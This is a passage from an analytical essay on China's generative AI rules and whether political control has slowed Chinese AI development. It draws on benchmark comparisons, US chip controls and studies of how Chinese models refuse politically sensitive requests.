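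Under the draft, the provider is responsible as the producer of the answer, even though the user asked the question. It has to filter out answers that break the rules and, within three months, retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat. Preventing a repeat is hard because the next user can rephrase the question. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also commented for DigiChina, pointed out that keyword censorship does not work on these models, so companies have to train them not to produce answers that could cause political trouble. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, officials can fine it and suspend or end the service.

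The provider is still responsible under the final text. It must promptly stop and remove the answer, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report to the authorities, but it has no three-month deadline. Officials can suspend the service in serious cases. The rule sets no fine, though fines remain possible under higher laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

The deep synthesis provisions already required providers to keep records of illegal content and report it, so the duty to report adds little extra work. The provider has gained time and flexibility, but no freedom over the answer itself.

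The exemption for chatbots that companies offer only to their own staff has limits. Sun and Zeng read the two earlier rules as covering services to businesses as well as the public.

### What the changes imply for Kewalramani's dilemma

Applying Kewalramani's 2018 reasoning to these texts is an inference, not his stated view. The clauses on values (Articles 6 and 11 of the first rule and Article 4 of each of the other two) support him best. The 2023 revision also supports him, because regulators would have had little reason to retreat if they had thought control had no drawbacks. Sheehan writes that economic and technological shifts were changing how the state weighed political security against AI development.

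But the revision also shows that regulators can ease the dilemma without giving up political control. They relaxed the duties on accuracy, training data, deadlines and scope, but kept the political prohibitions and even extended the duty to uphold socialist values to users. Their one ideological concession was a change in wording. The draft required generated content itself to "reflect" the values, which makes little sense for something like a recipe, whereas the final text requires people to uphold them when providing or using a service.

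Much of the burden in the draft came from the requirement that content be true. That requirement has no necessary connection with the party's values, and a democracy could make the same mistake. The draft is therefore better evidence that Chinese regulators can write burdensome rules than that socialist values make the rules burdensome.

### Rules and laws since 2023

Two later measures moved the balance in different directions. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued the first, a set of labelling measures that took effect that September, together with a mandatory technical standard. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, the measures implement the labelling duties in all three earlier rules. AI-generated content needs a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. App stores must ask whether an app offers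 generative AI and check its labelling materials, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains.

Companies complied in visible ways. Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot, for example, now shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Law professor Zhang Linghan, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the rule was meant to curb false and harmful information and make it traceable without spoiling the user's experience. Labeling increases content security and companies' work, but adds no new duty to promote the party's values.

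The second measure, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, favours development. The standing committee of the National People's Congress passed it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI.

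The legislature has added support for AI to a law that ranks above the interim measures, but any one company would find it hard to enforce a promise of state support. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the same amendment raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties. Because the three AI rules rest partly on that law, some breaches of them may bring higher fines.

The amendment also took the place, at least for now, of a general AI law. The State Council announced preparations for that law in June 2023, and Sheehan expected it to build on the three rules. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that work on a single law has stalled and that Beijing now prefers a more flexible framework. Companies therefore still have to follow the separate rules, including their clauses on the party's values.

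## Whether control has slowed Chinese AI

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones, and for most of that year they were catching up. China's content rules were in force the whole time. Reports of serious delays came only in November, and they attributed the delays to American restrictions, not Chinese ones. This counts against any claim that political control stops China from building strong AI, but it does not refute Kewalramani's milder 2018 prediction.

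### How far behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made one of the more careful measurements. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics (CAISI 2026). Using a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, it found DeepSeek's model roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

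DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Those scores are too close to full marks to show which model is ahead. On a private software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

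Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Other estimates are percentages and look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These figures don't convert into months, and comparing one series with another is risky. Bloomberg Intelligence tracked a single measure over time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, reported that the gap on that measure averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026 and then fell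 to 6%.

The following month, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It ranked third on a broader ranking by the evaluator Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in October, three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

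K3 did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers placed it "significantly below" the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Even in hacking, though, Chinese models were catching up. UK AISI had found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026).

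### Size and spread

The 2030 target of RMB 1 trillion for core AI is a weak test of Kewalramani's argument, because command innovation can make an industry bigger without making it more inventive. The total also depends on which companies officials count.

Use abroad is a better test, since foreigners can choose other models. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download, modify and run them, whereas the top American ones are mostly closed. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, describe this as part of a diplomatic campaign. In July Xi Jinping went to Shanghai's annual AI conference for the first time, promised support for open-source models and offered AI as an "international public good".

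Price also helps Chinese models. K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it for text. CAISI found a more mixed result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The number of people who use these models is much harder to determine. Nobody has to report running a downloaded model on a private server, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a whole bank. The attention K3 received in Washington and on the stock market shows that people took it seriously as a competitor, but doesn't show that it is widely used.

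### What the models refuse to say

The rules' effect on political answers is easier to measure. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to each model 100 times. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

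BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Censorship of the Chinese internet could explain some of this, because models can't learn from text that censors have deleted. If it explained everything, the Chinese models should have done far better in English, but they did only somewhat better. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, dates from before the interim measures took effect. That fits with the rules having an effect, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not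 claim to have shown cause and effect.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided some of these problems by changing only the place named in a request. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, planned a petition for a Canadian city but refused to plan one for Chinese cities.

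American models showed a milder version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' gap in outright refusals was about 42 points smaller, partly because they dodged more questions instead of refusing them. The experiment shows that the models treat Chinese politics as a special case, but not whether this is due to regulation, training data or a company's own caution.

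Political slant is separate from refusal. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable each description was. The ratings differed by region, and also between Chinese models aimed at users in China and those aimed at users abroad. Companies may therefore have some room to adjust a model's politics to its market.

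The refusals are narrow, which matters for Kewalramani's argument. A model that refuses to help with a petition in Shanghai can still write software for a company there.

### What compliance costs

Besides the tests before launch, companies face audits by special CAC teams, which check how often a model gives acceptable answers to political questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote BaiChuan as saying that it stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. Other companies, including 360, improved the filters that block political and pornographic content.

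Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, wrote the chapter on China in a report on AI and free expression by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). He argues that the duties affect every phase of a model's development, starting with the training data, from which developers have to exclude politically sensitive material. If so, compliance takes more than adding a filter at the end. It is unclear how much capability a model loses from excluding this material, since political text is a small part of what it needs to learn mathematics or code.

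There are few hard figures on how much the rules burden companies. Companies have little reason to publish how long approval took, how many people work on compliance or which products they gave up. According to CAC statistics, 238 generative AI services completed their filing in 2024, so the procedure did not close the market. But that number leaves out companies that withdrew or never applied, and it doesn't show how long the others waited.

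Control also makes Chinese models less useful to their users. The Chinese models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to. A company that fears punishment for one bad answer may prefer to block many harmless ones. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

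Control also protected Chinese companies from foreign competition in their home market. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Chen describes a de facto ban on most foreign models. This protection may have helped Chinese developers grow, or it may have made them complacent, as Kewalramani feared state support would do to the national champions.

### Chips, money and people

American chip controls are the best-supported explanation for the delays of late 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese labs had used such centres to run their work on Nvidia's processors without importing them.

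Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the newspaper's sources said the rule could push the launch into 2027. Tencent has also announced a delay to its next model, which an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed on the chip curbs.

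Z.ai's problems began before the rule took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This had already delayed GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also treats the two measures as a joint threat to methods that Chinese labs had long relied on.

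The timing supports this explanation. The interim measures had applied since August 2023, and Chinese labs narrowed the gap under them. The delays came just after American policy changed, while the Chinese content rules stayed the same. However, Chinese executives can safely blame Washington for a late model but would be unwise to blame the CAC, so they will tend to understate the effect of censorship in public.

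Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the US controls to restrict China's supply of advanced chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

A shortage of investment is another plausible cause. Stanford's index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, about half of a worldwide total of $581.7 billion. In 2017, Chinese start-ups had attracted more AI investment than American ones. Z.ai, which competes with OpenAI, was worth only $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI. Political control could have contributed to this shortage, because investors have seen regulators close an app overnight. That would be an indirect effect of the party's power over companies, and hard to attribute to the clauses on socialist values.

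A general lack of talent looks less likely. In the same index, China has 41% of top AI papers and 30 notable models, compared with 50 from the United States. These figures don't test Kewalramani's narrower claim that control puts off foreign specialists. China may have trained enough of its own people for that to matter less than he expected.

### Compatible with control, or paid for elsewhere

Political control may have slowed Chinese AI even if the gap with the leading models is small. Without it, Chinese labs might have caught up or gone ahead, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret, because a lab that trains on the outputs of its rivals' models can stay a few months behind them even if conditions for original work at home are poor. No Chinese model has been at the very front since 2023, which is consistent with Kewalramani's worry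 about innovation but equally consistent with a shortage of chips.

A large gap would not show that control was to blame, either. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. If that happens, Chinese labs will have fewer chips than in July 2026, when K3 ranked third in the world, but much the same content rules.

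Chinese models trail clearly in hacking and in unfamiliar software tasks, where socialist values have little bearing. If the content rules were the main reason, one would expect the models to do worst where politics matters and to keep up in technical work. The pattern is rough evidence that the lag comes mainly from computing power or training methods, though the rules could still slow development in general, for example by taking up engineers' time with filters.

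There is a strong case that control and fast development are compatible. China required its companies to censor their models, and within three years those companies were competing with the best in the world. The party has also kept most of the burden off the parts of AI it wants most, since laboratories can do research without offering anything to the public.

The other reading is that control does harm China, but mainly in political speech, openness and trust abroad. The refusal studies support the claim about political speech well. Users in China get worse answers about their own country and less help with lawful political activity. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments learn about grievances from the criticism they tolerate. The party may therefore lose some of that information when a model refuses to help with criticism.

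There is less evidence on trust. Open weights address part of the suspicion Kewalramani described in 2018, because a foreign company can run a Chinese model on its own machines and keep its data there. But the model may still have political biases, and Pan and Xu warn that companies abroad could unintentionally pass its censorship on to their users.
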